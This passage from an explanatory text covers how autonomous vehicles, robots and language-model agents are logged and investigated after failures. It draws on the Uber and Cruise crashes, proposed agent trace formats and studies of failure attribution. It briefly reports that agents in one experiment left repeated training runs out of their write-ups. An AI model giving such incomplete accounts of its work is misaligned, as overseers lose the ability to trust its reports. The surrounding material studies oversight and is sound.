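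Software versions also matter in this case. A month before the incident, Waymo had notified the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the regulator is now investigating whether the fix worked. To judge that, it has to know which version each car was running during each incident.

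### How often, how long and for whom

A car travelling at 15 m/s moves 15 metres between log entries if it records its state once a second, and 1.5 metres if it records ten times a second. For data that changes irregularly, such as an object's classification, the software can also add an entry whenever the value changes.

Video takes up far more storage than decisions do. If eight cameras each produce 5 megabytes a second, an hour of driving fills 144 gigabytes. Ten decision entries a second, at a kilobyte each, fill 36 megabytes. A company can therefore keep decisions for months, but will usually want to delete most of its video much sooner. Systems commonly record video in a loop, overwriting old footage unless an event such as a collision triggers them to save it. The choice of trigger determines which questions anyone can answer later. The robotaxi in Austin hit nothing, so a recorder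 that saved data only after a crash would have kept no evidence of what happened.

Access to these records depends partly on the law. In the US, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in a car's event recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order, with an exception for federal safety investigations. This protects private motorists, but a robotaxi company owns both the car and its logs. The company sees the evidence first, and it also decides what to disclose unless an authority can demand the full record.

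### Recorders in vehicles and robots

An event data recorder saves a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed, braking, seat-belt use and airbag deployment. For years the usual standard was five seconds before the crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that raises this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second for future vehicles. These recorders do not show what the car's software perceived, and they may not show whether a person or the software was driving.

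A second device, the data storage system for automated driving, records who was in control. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires the device to record when the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a serious fault. The device must hold 2,500 time-stamped entries, intended to cover about six months of use. An investigator can learn from these entries that the software was driving and gave no warning, but not that it had classified a shadow as an obstacle.

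In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on aircraft flight data recorders. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) outlines what it should store, including motor commands, joint positions, the state of the robot's internet connection and the high-level decisions of its AI. The connection matters because a robot that relies on a remote server to understand speech may fail when the connection drops, and its motor data would not show why. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for such a recorder, which can be a separate device or a software module. IEEE 7001's levels for investigators follow a similar progression, from a basic recorder to logged decisions and then logged reasons.

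In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out an accident involving a wearable robot. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then considered their testimony alongside the ethical black box data. Investigators need testimony as well as data because the data can show when a motor moved, but only the wearer can describe what they were trying to do.

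### Records for language-model agents

The equivalent record for a language-model agent is a trace, an ordered log of its instructions, tool calls, results and changes to its memory. A trace can be far too long for most readers. For this reason Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, a compact record that the agent issues with each decision. It contains:

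- a summary of the plan, including the main decision points and rejected alternatives;
- references to the documents the agent used;
- the inputs, outputs and errors of its tools;
- any safety rules it triggered and any differences in how it treats groups of people;
- signatures and times;
- an estimate of the energy and computing it used, where available.

The packet also includes hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Changing even one character of a document changes its hash, so an auditor can check whether a document is the one the agent used.

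Raza and colleagues would also use the packet to decide whether an agent's decision may take effect. Software would release the decision only if the packet is signed, its hashes match the trace, the plan matches the actions closely enough, and the measured difference between groups is below a set limit. Otherwise it would alert a person and undo the action. If the agent ranks job applicants, the software could hold back a rejection until someone has reviewed it. The check has to come before any step that can't be undone, such as sending the rejection email. The software would also need a history of earlier decisions, because it can't measure a difference between groups from one rejection. The packet is still a proposal, and Raza and colleagues have not tested it in a working system or with users.

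*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for signed traces that would work across vendors and cover messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events. A signature lets a reader detect later changes to the record, but it cannot guarantee that the record was complete or accurate when it was signed. If the agent writes its own plan summary, the signature will preserve any mistake in it. The software that runs the tools should therefore write the entries about tool calls. In Epoch AI's experiment, the agents' write-ups omitted repeated training runs, but readers could find them because separate transcripts existed.

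### Which records are mandatory

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Record | Place | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | EU | Mandatory in all new cars and vans since July 2024 |
| Event data recorder | US | Voluntary, but a recorder that a manufacturer installs must meet federal requirements |
| Data storage for automated driving | EU, Japan and others that apply UN Regulation 157 | Mandatory for lane-keeping systems approved under the regulation |
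| Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | California | Mandatory for autonomous vehicles in public service; companies must keep the data for three years |
| Safety decisions of machinery that changes its behaviour by learning | EU | Due to become mandatory in January 2027, with data kept for one year |
| Automatic logs of high-risk AI systems | EU | Mandatory from December 2027 or August 2028, with logs generally kept for at least six months |
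| Ethical black box and Minimal Explanation Packet | Everywhere | Voluntary |

No general EU or US law yet requires companies to keep traces from their language-model agents, though narrower record-keeping rules may cover those traces. In hiring, for example, California has required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, and US federal rules require covered employers to keep hiring records for at least one year. Where no such rule applies, an employer could delete the traces it would need to explain why it rejected an applicant.

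### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. A safety driver sat at the wheel. Uber gave investigators data covering the car's entire 39 minutes on public roads. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses this data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. In the table, lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

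| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, from lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
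| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

The log showed that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and reported no sensor faults. To explain why it did not brake, investigators also needed to know how Uber had designed the software. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. A log with one entry a second, at three, two and one seconds before impact, would have missed the change to "unknown object" at 1.5 seconds.

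Uber had introduced the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, as they do in the taxi that brakes for shadows. The car covered about 19 metres during that second. It still did not brake hard after the delay, because it was designed to do so only if hard braking would prevent the collision. It hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The published timeline does not show why the classifier kept switching between labels such as "vehicle" and "bicycle" for the pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, but this does not explain the switching. It is also unclear, because of a small communication delay, whether the car had started to slow down before the safety driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

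Investigators needed other records to find out what the driver had been doing. She said her personal phone was in her bag and she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log showed no interaction at the time. A cabin camera showed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes, and records from a video service showed her account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The camera could not see the phone, so no single record was enough.

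Uber kept weaker records of its own supervision. Managers sometimes checked the cabin videos for phone use but made a note only when they found a violation, so the company could not document how often it had checked.

Uber and Volvo, which built the car, also used the data to simulate the crash with different systems. Uber tested its software from six months later and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Both companies were testing their own products, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so these results are less certain than the timeline. Volvo's standard recorders covered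 only 8 to 15 seconds, but their independent record of the car's movement matched Uber's data.

### The Cruise crash of 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then dragged her about 6 metres. The public record is unusually detailed because Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told the authorities.

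The taxi's data showed why it moved again. Just before impact, only the pedestrian's raised leg was visible to the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on. The software misjudged her position and registered a collision on the taxi's side. The taxi was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after this kind of side collision. It was already in that lane, but its map marked the edge of the lane wrongly, so it drove on. It finally stopped because one wheel was no longer turning in step with the others, which the software treated as a fault.

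The software had also classified the pedestrian only intermittently, as in the Uber case. Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the dragging because, after a collision, Cruise's software responded to an unclassified object in the same way as to a pedestrian. The same pattern in two logs can therefore matter in one system but not in another, and an investigator who compared only the logs might have blamed the intermittent classification.

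The data alone could not show whether a careful human driver would have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that, to avoid her, the taxi would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, at about the moment she landed in its lane. It started braking 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent used published research on reaction times to conclude that a human would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on afterwards.

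The taxi's data also could not show what Cruise's staff knew or what they told regulators. Employees at first had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. In exchange for a copy of this video, the police let Cruise remove the taxi instead of impounding it. The full 45-second version became available at 2:14 the next morning, but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28, after the rest of the data had uploaded. By then an engineer had worked out from other data that the taxi had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and had told colleagues.

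More than 100 employees had received this information before Cruise met regulators later that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, staff played or tried to play the full video at these meetings, but poor internet connections may have prevented some officials from seeing it, and staff did not mention the dragging. A forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had shown California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Cruise's access logs recorded who had opened the database of photographs from the scene, but not which photographs each person had viewed.

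Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and General Motors, concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead, but it had not interviewed the regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Claims Journal (2024) reported in November that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 fine. Exponent's engineering analysis also depended on data that Cruise supplied, and the public version blacks out much of the explanation of how the software detected collisions, so outsiders can follow the reasoning but cannot check all of it.

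### When there is no reason to record

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that an ethical black box would let investigators discover "exactly why" a robot made a wrong decision. The argument concerns an ethical governor, a component that evaluates the robot's possible actions on ethical grounds. If the governor applies explicit rules, its internal states are also the reasons for its evaluations, so a recorder can store those reasons.

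A learned policy may have nothing comparable to store, because an investigator could have all its activations and still be unable to read a reason from them. CW-Net's concept scores and an agent's chain of thought are easier to read, but a log of either may omit some of what influenced the decision.

For a learned policy, the most useful record is often one that lets engineers run the decision again. They need the exact input, the network's weights, the software version and any random numbers used. They can then remove the shadow from the taxi's camera images and see whether the policy still chooses to brake. Companies that use a language model over the internet may be unable to do this, because the provider can change or withdraw the model, and the trace may then be the only evidence left.

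### Withheld and private records

Cruise's data about the dragging was intact, but the company left the dragging out of what it told officials. Signing the taxi's log would not have prevented that. A stronger safeguard would be to require companies to send a list of all relevant files, with their hashes, to an independent body within hours of a serious crash. Investigators would then know which files to ask for and could tell whether anyone had altered the files.

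Detailed records also expose people who never agreed to be recorded. A household robot may record conversations, and an agent's trace may include private emails. Storing a hash of an email instead of the email itself protects the contents, but nobody can reconstruct the email from the hash if the original is gone. Companies can instead encrypt sensitive data, limit who can open it and delete it after a fixed period unless investigators need it.

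Privacy precautions can also slow an investigation. On the night of the Cruise crash, a contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the taxi had moved. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures to the usual staff channel. He believed this was to protect the pedestrian's privacy. The photographs did not reach the company's database until nearly five hours after the crash. A restricted channel for sensitive evidence could have protected her privacy without the delay.

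## Diagnosing a fault and choosing how to intervene

When the driverless taxi brakes for a shadow and the car behind hits it, the company has to deal with the danger, find the fault and keep it from recurring. It makes sense to work in this order:

1. Make the situation safe. The safety driver takes the wheel or parks the taxi, and the company considers suspending other taxis that run the same software.
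2. Locate the failing component. If the logged camera images show an empty road but the detector's output contains an obstacle, the fault is in the detector and not in the planner.
3. Reproduce the failure in a simulator or on a closed track.
4. Find a change that averts it.
5. Apply the change and retest the taxi.

The situation usually has to be made safe before anyone can diagnose the fault, and the obvious response is not always the safe one. The Cruise taxi tried to pull over with a pedestrian underneath it because it had misjudged the type of collision. Engineers should therefore choose a default response that does little harm even when the software's diagnosis is wrong.

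Even under pressure to fix a failure quickly, a team should first reproduce it to learn how often it happens, because that rate determines how many drives they need to test the fix. Suppose the taxi brakes for the shadow on one drive in five. If engineers change the detector and then complete ten drives without hard braking, they have little evidence that the change worked, because the old software had an 11% chance of doing the same. Its chance of completing fourteen such drives is 4%. Engineers should also retest scenes that the taxi used to handle well, such as pedestrians standing in the shade, because a detector that ignores everything dark would pass every test with shadows.

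### Matching the intervention to the explanation

What a person needs to know about a fault depends on what they can do about it and how soon they have to act.

| Intervention | What the person needs to know | Usual time available |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | That something is wrong, and that stopping here is safe | Seconds |
| Take over | What the system is doing and which hazard to deal with | Seconds |
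| Change the surroundings | Which object or condition is in the way, and where to move it | Minutes |
| Restrict use | The conditions in which the fault occurs | Hours |
| Adjust a setting | Which setting controls the fault, and what else it affects | Days |
| Retrain | Which situations the policy handles badly, and what in its training led to that | Weeks |

A company can restrict use before it understands the cause of a fault. If the taxi brakes for shadows only when the sun is low, the company can keep its cars off the affected streets in the early morning and evening while engineers look for the reason. The company loses some trips, but the restriction is easy to reverse.

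Adjusting a setting is quick but can replace one danger with another, as Uber's one-second braking delay did in Tempe. A sensitivity ranking can show which setting most affects false braking, but the engineer also has to measure how that setting affects braking for real obstacles.

Retraining can remove a fault that no single setting controls. But it may also change the policy's behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault, so the company has to repeat much of its earlier testing.

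### What reproduces a crash and what averts it

An engineer needs a set of conditions that is enough to cause a crash in order to reproduce it, but needs to know which conditions to remove in order to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation for each purpose and shows that knowing one does not automatically give the other.

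In their main example, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track with obstacles. They treat the network as a black box and build a simple causal model of one crash. Each obstacle i has a variable vᵢ, which is 1 if the obstacle is on the track and 0 if the engineer has removed it. The outcome O is 1 if the simulated drive ends in the same crash as the original, and 0 otherwise. The shape of the track stays fixed, and removing one obstacle does not move the others.

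A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles S that gives O = 1 when placed alone on an empty track, where no smaller part of S does so. A necessary explanation is a set of obstacles N whose removal from the full crash scene gives O = 0, where removing only part of N does not.

In one crash, the car hits obstacle 6. The simulations give these results:

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
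| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 form a sufficient explanation, so an engineer can use those three to recreate the crash. But removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place. The engineer has to remove both, so obstacles 1 and 3 form a necessary explanation. Necessary explanations therefore solve the problem that backup causes pose for simple counterfactuals. Likewise, when the taxi's camera and radar both report a phantom obstacle, the two reports together are a necessary explanation of the braking.

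Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent this crash, since the car can't hit something that isn't there. This explanation is unhelpful, so in their experiments Yaacov and colleagues do not let the software remove the obstacle the car hit.

### Searching by responsibility

With 19 obstacles there are more than 500,000 possible sets to remove, too many to simulate them all. Yaacov and colleagues narrow the search by estimating each obstacle's degree of responsibility, which is

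1 / |N|,

where N is the smallest necessary explanation that contains the obstacle. If no necessary explanation contains it, its responsibility is 0. Obstacles 1 and 3 each have a responsibility of 1/2, because removing either works only together with the other. An obstacle whose removal averts the crash by itself has a responsibility of 1.

Calculating responsibility exactly would take as long as the full search, so the algorithm estimates it from a sample:

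1. Simulate the original crash.
2. Remove 50 random sets of obstacles, one set at a time, and simulate each result.
3. Keep the sets whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller set that also worked.
4. Give each obstacle the score 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that contains it.
5. Starting again from the full scene, remove obstacles in order of their scores until the outcome changes.
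6. Test smaller parts of the removed group, to find out which obstacles the engineer could have left in place.

If removing every movable obstacle would avert the crash, the algorithm always finds a set that works. A bad sample slows the search but doesn't make the result wrong. The group from step 5 limits how small the set can be, so a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the scene.

The researchers compared the guided search with an exhaustive search that tries single obstacles first, then pairs, and so on. The guided search needed fewer simulated drives in every setting they tested, but the difference depended heavily on the track. On a long, wide track with lane shifts and 15 obstacles, the guided search needed 52 drives and the exhaustive one 161. On a curve with 19 obstacles in MetaDrive, a more realistic simulator, they needed 324 and 340. On a short, narrow track with 19 obstacles,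 the guided search still took 2,305 drives, or more than six hours if each lasts ten seconds.

Knowing which obstacles matter also helps an engineer find a small change that averts the crash. The researchers allowed 400 simulated drives per crash. They used a third of these to find necessary explanations and the rest to try moving only the obstacles in those explanations. In the simpler simulator, this method always averted the original crash. In MetaDrive it sometimes failed, but it succeeded more often than random search or an earlier method called DeCaF, and it usually changed the scene less. On the lane-shift track with 15 obstacles, the altered scene was on average 0.12 units from the original, compared with 0.25 for DeCaF and 0.39 for random search.

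### What the obstacles cannot explain

The software counts a removal as averting the crash if the car no longer hits the same obstacle, so a car that misses obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 9 still counts. Before relying on a necessary explanation, an engineer should therefore check that the car reached the end of the track. Sufficient explanations need a similar check because they guarantee the crash only on a track with no other obstacles. An extra obstacle could steer the car onto a safer path.

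The method also needs a simulator that reproduces the failure. If the taxi brakes because low sunlight scatters in a dirty lens, and the simulator renders a clean lens, the crash won't occur in simulation and the method can't analyse it. The method can identify only elements that someone has listed as removable.

One crash may have several necessary explanations, and the method does not determine which of them to act on. That choice depends on what people can change. For example, a warehouse manager can move a rack more easily than a pillar.

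A more basic limitation is that the explanation includes only parts of the scene and leaves out the controller. A competent driver would have steered around all the obstacles, so the fault is in the neural network, yet the explanation is "obstacles 1 and 3". That may be enough in a warehouse, where the manager can keep those two spots clear, but a taxi company can't clear the streets of shadows and parked vans. Its engineers can still use the explanation to choose tests and training data. For example, they could move obstacles 1 and 3 a little at a time to find where the crashes begin.

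### When a fault has two causes

A repair can fail because the diagnosis named only one of two causes. *Which Hand Was Late?* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) studied this with a simulated two-armed robot that opens a locked door. One hand must turn the key and hold it while the other pushes hard enough to open the door. The force required varies between attempts, and the robot can't observe it.

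The researchers replayed 386 failed attempts with different corrections:

| Cause of failure | Attempts | Fixed by better timing | Fixed by pushing harder | Fixed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands acted at different times | 133 | 127 | | |
| Push too weak | 134 | | 81 | |
| Both | 119 | 3 | 0 | 81 |

A diagnosis that always named a single cause led to the repair of 211 attempts within two tries. A simpler policy repaired 297 by checking only whether the hands had acted at the same time, applying the matching correction and, if that failed, applying both corrections. Software that knew the true cause repaired more attempts than the simpler policy on the first try (289 compared with 200), but no more within two tries.

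The simpler policy did well because some of these causes are impossible to tell apart in advance. When the hand with the key is late, the robot's sensors can't show whether the push would also have been too weak. The correct diagnosis is then that the hand was late and the push may also have been too weak, and the way to learn more is to try a repair. This works for a stuck door, where another attempt does no harm, but not for a car that fails to brake, where another attempt could cause a crash.

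Bonin and colleagues also asked a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) which hand had been late. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its answers about the hand with the key scored from 0.47 to 0.98, depending on the question's wording. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.99, so the information was present in the model, but some wordings failed to elicit it. A company that uses such a model to diagnose failures should test several wordings on failures whose causes it knows.

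### Explaining a failure to someone who can help

When a robot gets stuck in a home or a warehouse, the nearest person is rarely an engineer. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested which explanations help untrained people identify the cause and choose a remedy. The study simulated a robot that carries objects from a table to a kitchen counter and can fail for six reasons. For example, the target object may be hidden by another or too far away, or the robot may have lost track of its own position.

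Seventy people watched six failures without any explanation. They then watched twelve more, with no explanation or with one of four kinds. If the robot could not see the object, the explanations contained:

- the failed action: the robot could not find the object;
- the action and its cause: it could not find the object because something hid it;
- the action and what came before: it finished scanning but could not find the object;
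- all of these.

Between the two rounds, people improved significantly more at choosing remedies when the explanation included the cause (p = 0.007) or the previous action (p = 0.006) than when they got no explanation. The fullest explanation worked best overall and was especially valuable for faults that people can't see, such as a robot that has lost its position. An earlier study with 45 people, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020), found that naming the cause led to more correct remedies than naming only the failed action.

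Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write such explanations. In a simulated office it had not seen before, its explanations were correct 82% of the time. People who read them did about as well as people who read the researchers' own, though with 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The network sometimes confused "too far away" with "too close to other objects", which could lead a helper to push the object towards the robot instead of clearing space around it.

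The participants in these studies chose remedies on a screen, but in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 people worked with a real robot that put household items on a shelf and sometimes needed their help. The robot gave a short, medium or detailed explanation when it needed help. For example, if it couldn't reach the right part of the shelf, in the short version it said that it could not place the object, then "Place it for me". The medium version added the reason. In the detailed version, the robot also mentioned what it had managed to do so far and asked the person to put the object in the place it could not reach.

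For this failure, 2 of the 11 people who heard the short version (18%) did the right thing in the first round, compared with 20 of the 33 who heard the detailed one (61%). Many of the others put the object on the upper shelf, where the robot could have put it, when it belonged on the lower one. People who heard only the short version did no better in the third and fourth rounds, so practice alone did not teach them the right response.

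More detail did not always help. When the robot couldn't pick something up, people solved the problem whether the explanation was short or detailed, because they could see what to do. When an object was too heavy to carry, 82% succeeded with the short explanation, 55% with the medium one and 97% with the detailed one. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a reason without a clear remedy can confuse people. But the first two groups had only 11 people each, so the drop from 82% to 55% is a difference of three people and could be chance.

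The detailed version differed from the short one in both its reasons and its request, so the study can't show which difference mattered. The mistakes on the shelf suggest the request did, since people understood that they should place the object but not where. Designers should therefore write messages that state exactly what the helper needs to do, and add the cause when the helper can't see it.

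People's preferences are a poor guide to the explanations they need. Khanna and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between the three versions, even though most people who heard the short one put the object in the wrong place. In a study of a robot that fetches medical items, *RFM-HRI* (2026) reports that 63.9% of users preferred the robot to speak openly about a failure. Their preferences did not vary significantly with the type of failure, whereas the success of Khanna's helpers varied greatly with it. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that people mostly considered a failure least severe when the robot noticed it at once and began to correct it. That is a reason for a robot to acknowledge its mistakes, but it doesn't show that acknowledgement helps anyone fix them.

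Sometimes the helper only has to correct the robot's information about its surroundings. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets users do this with a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, the software checks whether the robot has information about that kind of object, whether it has located one nearby, and whether some condition blocks the action, then reports what it finds. If the robot has the microwave recorded as closed, the user can reply "But the microwave is open!" and the software updates the record. If the robot has missed a cup, the software can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

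This lets the user act on the explanation immediately, without an engineer. It doesn't help when the robot lacks a skill, such as cutting an apple. The user can also be wrong, so a spoken correction should not override a check that prevents injury. Besch and colleagues tested the system's accuracy but have not yet shown that users recover from more failures with it.

### Finding the faulty step in an agent's run

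To repair a language-model agent, an engineer has to find where a long run went wrong. Suppose an agent assumes at step 5 that a network parameter is 40, uses it in a calculation at step 12 and presents the result at step 20. The user replies that the value in the configuration file is 42. The mistake becomes visible at step 20, but the engineer has to fix whatever allowed the agent to guess at step 5.

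Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined this problem and built a test set for it, called Who&When. They call an error decisive if correcting it, and letting later steps adapt, would turn the failed run into a success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. A decisive error resembles a necessary explanation, with steps in place of obstacles. Yaacov and colleagues test necessity by rerunning the simulation, whereas three experts identified the decisive errors in Who&When by reading the logs of 184 failures, most of them from teams of several agents.

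The experts needed 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers. Language models did much worse. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Results have improved since then, but they depend greatly on the kind of failure:

| Failures | Method | Exact step found |
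|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 | Best method of 2025 | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 126 from automatically assembled teams | SIRCA | 44.4% |
| Who&When, 58 longer runs of a hand-built team | SIRCA, with five different models | 22% to 31% |
| CatchBench, 126 failures from Who&When | RecordRoute | 37.5% |
| TraceElephant, 218 natural failures | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro, 6,257 artificial failures | RecordRoute | 90.9% |

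*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the user's complaint and works backwards. A language model labels earlier steps by whether they introduced the error, passed it on or only displayed it. The software then links these steps in a graph and, without running the agent again, estimates which correction would have prevented the failure. Using newer and stronger language models did not clearly improve the results. On 50 telecommunications runs, some with several causes, the method found at least one true cause 47% of the time, but only about a fifth of the steps it named were correct.

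In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) find the faulty step with a small statistical model instead of a language model. They train it on failures whose faulty step is known, and it learns which words and fragments of text distinguish that step from the others in the same run. The model takes about a hundredth of a second per run.

The 27% accuracy on TraceElephant, a set of natural failures introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), is a better guide to what an engineer can expect than the 90.9% on Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers built Who&When Pro by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping only the errors that made the run fail. The answers are reliable because the researchers know which step they changed, but that step may also be easy to recognise. Duan and colleagues found the right step about 87% of the time even with the content words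 masked, which suggests that inserted errors differ from ordinary steps in form as well as in meaning. On software frameworks absent from its training, the model's accuracy fell to 49%, no better than always choosing the last step.

A failure may have more than one faulty step. In the example, the agent might have opened the configuration file at step 9, seen the value 42 and ignored it. Correcting either step 5 or step 9 would then have saved the run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps can pass the test, so choosing the earliest is a convention. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides a set of expert-labelled failures that allows for more than one reasonable answer. An engineer may well prefer to fix the later step, for example by making the agent check its assumptions against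 the file, because this would also catch other wrong guesses.

The right repair also depends on the type of error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced each of 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure. In 40 of them, that error was a bad decision. Better instructions might prevent a bad decision, but they won't repair a tool that returns wrong data.

For now, these methods are more useful for narrowing down the suspect steps than for identifying the faulty one. On CatchBench, the faulty step was among RecordRoute's top three 78% of the time. An engineer can read three steps in a few minutes, correct the most suspicious one in a test copy of the environment and let the agent continue from there. If the agent then succeeds several times where it used to fail, the engineer has much better evidence of the cause than the ranking gave.

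### When there is no time to read an explanation

An operator who has to act within seconds may be unable to use any explanation. In the Uber crash, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any wording to help the safety driver.

Drivers of partly automated cars usually get more warning, but not much. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical experiment, in which a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h signals the driver to take over when it is seven seconds from a collision ahead. The car covers about 195 metres in that time. The driver has been doing a memory task and must stop it before taking over.

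Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, the definition used in the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from under one second to almost twenty. With seven seconds of warning, the average driver would have a little over four left to avoid a crash. Drivers may not be fully in control even after they first respond. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed up to about 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

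People read around four words a second, so even a twelve-word message would take about three seconds to read, which is longer than the average driver needs to respond. Drivers would also be looking at the dashboard instead of the road while they read it. The pilots in Vogl's study had the same problem, becoming busier when the software displayed its reasoning.

A short spoken message can still help a driver. In 2015, Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested such messages in a driving simulator whose car braked automatically. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and preferred that message. Those who heard both drove most safely but felt worse. The useful message described the road, where the driver had to act, rather than the software. It also came before the car braked, so the results may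 not apply to a driver who suddenly has to take over.

Full explanations are of little use during an emergency, but operators can learn from them beforehand. A safety driver who knows from earlier trips that the taxi brakes for shadows can watch for cars behind when the sun is low, and has less to work out when the taxi brakes. A few minutes of training on known faults probably helps more than a better dashboard message.

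Designers can also give operators more time. A car at 100 km/h can't wait for someone to read an explanation, but a rover in a nuclear waste store can stop, and so can a language-model agent that is about to send a payment. If the software holds the payment until a person approves it, that person can read the agent's reason, check the invoice and refuse. Each approval takes a few minutes, and people who are asked too often will soon stop reading the reasons, so companies should require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

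## Testing explanations with the people who use them

A person who approves an agent's payments can read its reason for each one and still let a fraudulent invoice through. To find out whether the reasons help, the company has to give people both genuine and fraudulent invoices and count how many of each they approve with and without the reasons. Asking people whether they liked the reasons is quicker, and many researchers do only that. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that ratings record opinions and reveal little about whether an explanation serves its purpose, and propose measuring its effect on people's behaviour instead. The measure also has to show that people's decisions improved, because an explanation that leads people to approve every invoice changes their behaviour too.

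### Choosing a measure

The right test of an explanation depends on the question it is supposed to answer. Gyevnar and Towers describe tests in which people predict a system's next action, name its goal, or work out what would make it act differently. The table adds tests for reliance and repair.

| What the explanation is for | What participants do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Why the system acts as it does | Predict its next action in a new situation | People can often guess |
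| What it is trying to achieve | Pick its goal from a list | Researchers must train a separate system for each goal |
| What its behaviour depends on | Choose the change that would alter its action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |
| When to trust it | Accept or reject its advice | The test needs enough wrong advice |
| How to repair a fault | Choose or carry out a remedy | Researchers must know which remedies work |

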